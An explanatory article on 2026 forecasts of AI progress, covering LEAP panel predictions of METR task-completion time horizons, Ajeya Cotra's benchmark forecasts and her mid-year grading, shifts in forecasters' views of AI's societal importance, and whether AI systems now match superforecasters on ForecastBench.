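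Suppose a system completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes and 50% of those that take six hours. Its 80% horizon is 90 minutes and its 50% horizon is six hours. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to complete it. The system may finish in far less time.

LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. It also asked when a model would reach eight hours, about a full working day. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians:

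| Group | Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year a model reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. On 8 May, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year but was below the experts' median of 3 hours and 24 minutes and the superforecasters' median of 3 hours and 30 minutes. The record had already made most of the gain that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

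The experts' two medians imply different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another one and a quarter doublings, which at the same pace would happen around September 2027. The experts' date of 2030 implies at least two years per doubling. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. If they didn't mention a slowdown in their written explanations, an organiser could improve the forecasts by showing panellists what their answers imply.

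The final figure for 2026 will also depend on which models METR tests. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR may take some time to test a new model or skip it altogether, so a more capable model released in November could be left out of the 2026 figure.

Superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than experts in the XPT, but they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. Where the two groups disagreed in LEAP's fourth wave, experts still tended to predict faster progress.

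### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, whose benchmark forecasts for 2025 had mostly been too high, published a new set in January 2026. METR's 50% time horizon was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

Less than two months later, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, explained her 24-hour forecast. Growth at the average rate since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a few more because progress might have sped up recently. Her new guess was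 over 100 hours, if METR could find a way to measure it.

She explained that she had relied mainly on the long-run trend and allowed too little for recent acceleration. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than her change of mind suggests. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 12 hours, it would reach about 32 hours by the end of the year, which is above her January median but inside her original range. To reach 100 hours, it would have to double about every three months.

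The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. At the long-run pace, 5.3 hours would grow to only about 14 hours by December. Cotra knew how uncertain the estimate was, and she also gave weight to other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler.

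Cotra also gave a reason why time horizons might start to grow faster. A one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be split up. If AI agents can reliably complete two-week tasks, some agents could manage a larger project and assign its parts to others. She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. If it did work, the horizon could jump from weeks to years, and extrapolating from past results would be unreliable.

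She predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $30.5 billion to $110 billion. Planned Obsolescence describes this as about a fivefold increase, but it is a 3.6-fold increase. A fivefold increase would bring revenue to about $152 billion. If revenue turns out close to that figure, part of her forecast error will have come from this arithmetic mistake.

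### The ten tasks Cotra graded in August

In January, Cotra had also named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She graded these predictions as of 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026*, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
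|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple story game | Probably done | Make an excellent, much longer game | Not done |
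| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Several AI systems earned full marks at the July mathematics Olympiad. Cotra first counted the journal paper as done too, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-verified proofs. Others told her that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write a publishable paper. She concluded that AI had beaten her prediction "in spirit".

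Planned Obsolescence (2026) estimates that AI progress overall was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, well ahead in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and about on schedule in organising and video. This is her impression, and the number of tasks completed supports it only modestly. Her probabilities implied that AI would be able to do about five of the ten tasks by December, or about three by mid-August if successes were spread evenly over the year. By mid-August, AI had clearly or probably done three, or four if the mathematics paper counts.

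She gave no general cause for the faster pace, but she noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI. AI could therefore have reached her milestones quickly without advancing as fast elsewhere. This was one of her reasons for not automatically raising her probabilities of more extreme developments. She could test this explanation next year by including tasks with vaguer instructions.

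### Have forecasters changed their expectations?

LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from its first wave, nine months earlier, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

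| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved the most and roughly halved the gap between themselves and the experts. In 2025 they most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

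The institute's summary doesn't link these changes to earlier misses. Panellists may have remembered that their benchmark forecasts were too low, or responded to new models or to what others were saying about AI. Even someone who had never underestimated AI could reasonably revise upward after nine months of good results. The institute could search the written explanations for mentions of past errors to find out whether they played a part.

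### AI systems as forecasters

In LEAP's fifth wave, which the institute published in February 2026, the panel estimated when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which tests systems on questions about future events. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

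Some superforecasters expected an early AI win because many of the test's questions concern data such as share prices, which a computer can analyse quickly, and because the institute keeps testing new systems. One panellist wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The experts may have neglected this effect of luck on record scores in their LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts.

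In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. Good Judgment had described a large human lead on such questions a few months earlier.

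This doesn't settle the LEAP question, because matching superforecasters falls short of beating them, and a test that can't distinguish two scores doesn't show that they are equal. The institute also hasn't collected superforecasters' predictions since 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects more strongly. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. The paper also questions whether the leading systems make independent forecasts or mostly copy market prices, since one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but others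 can check both objections. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. To test for copying, it could withhold market prices from the AI systems and see how much worse their forecasts become.
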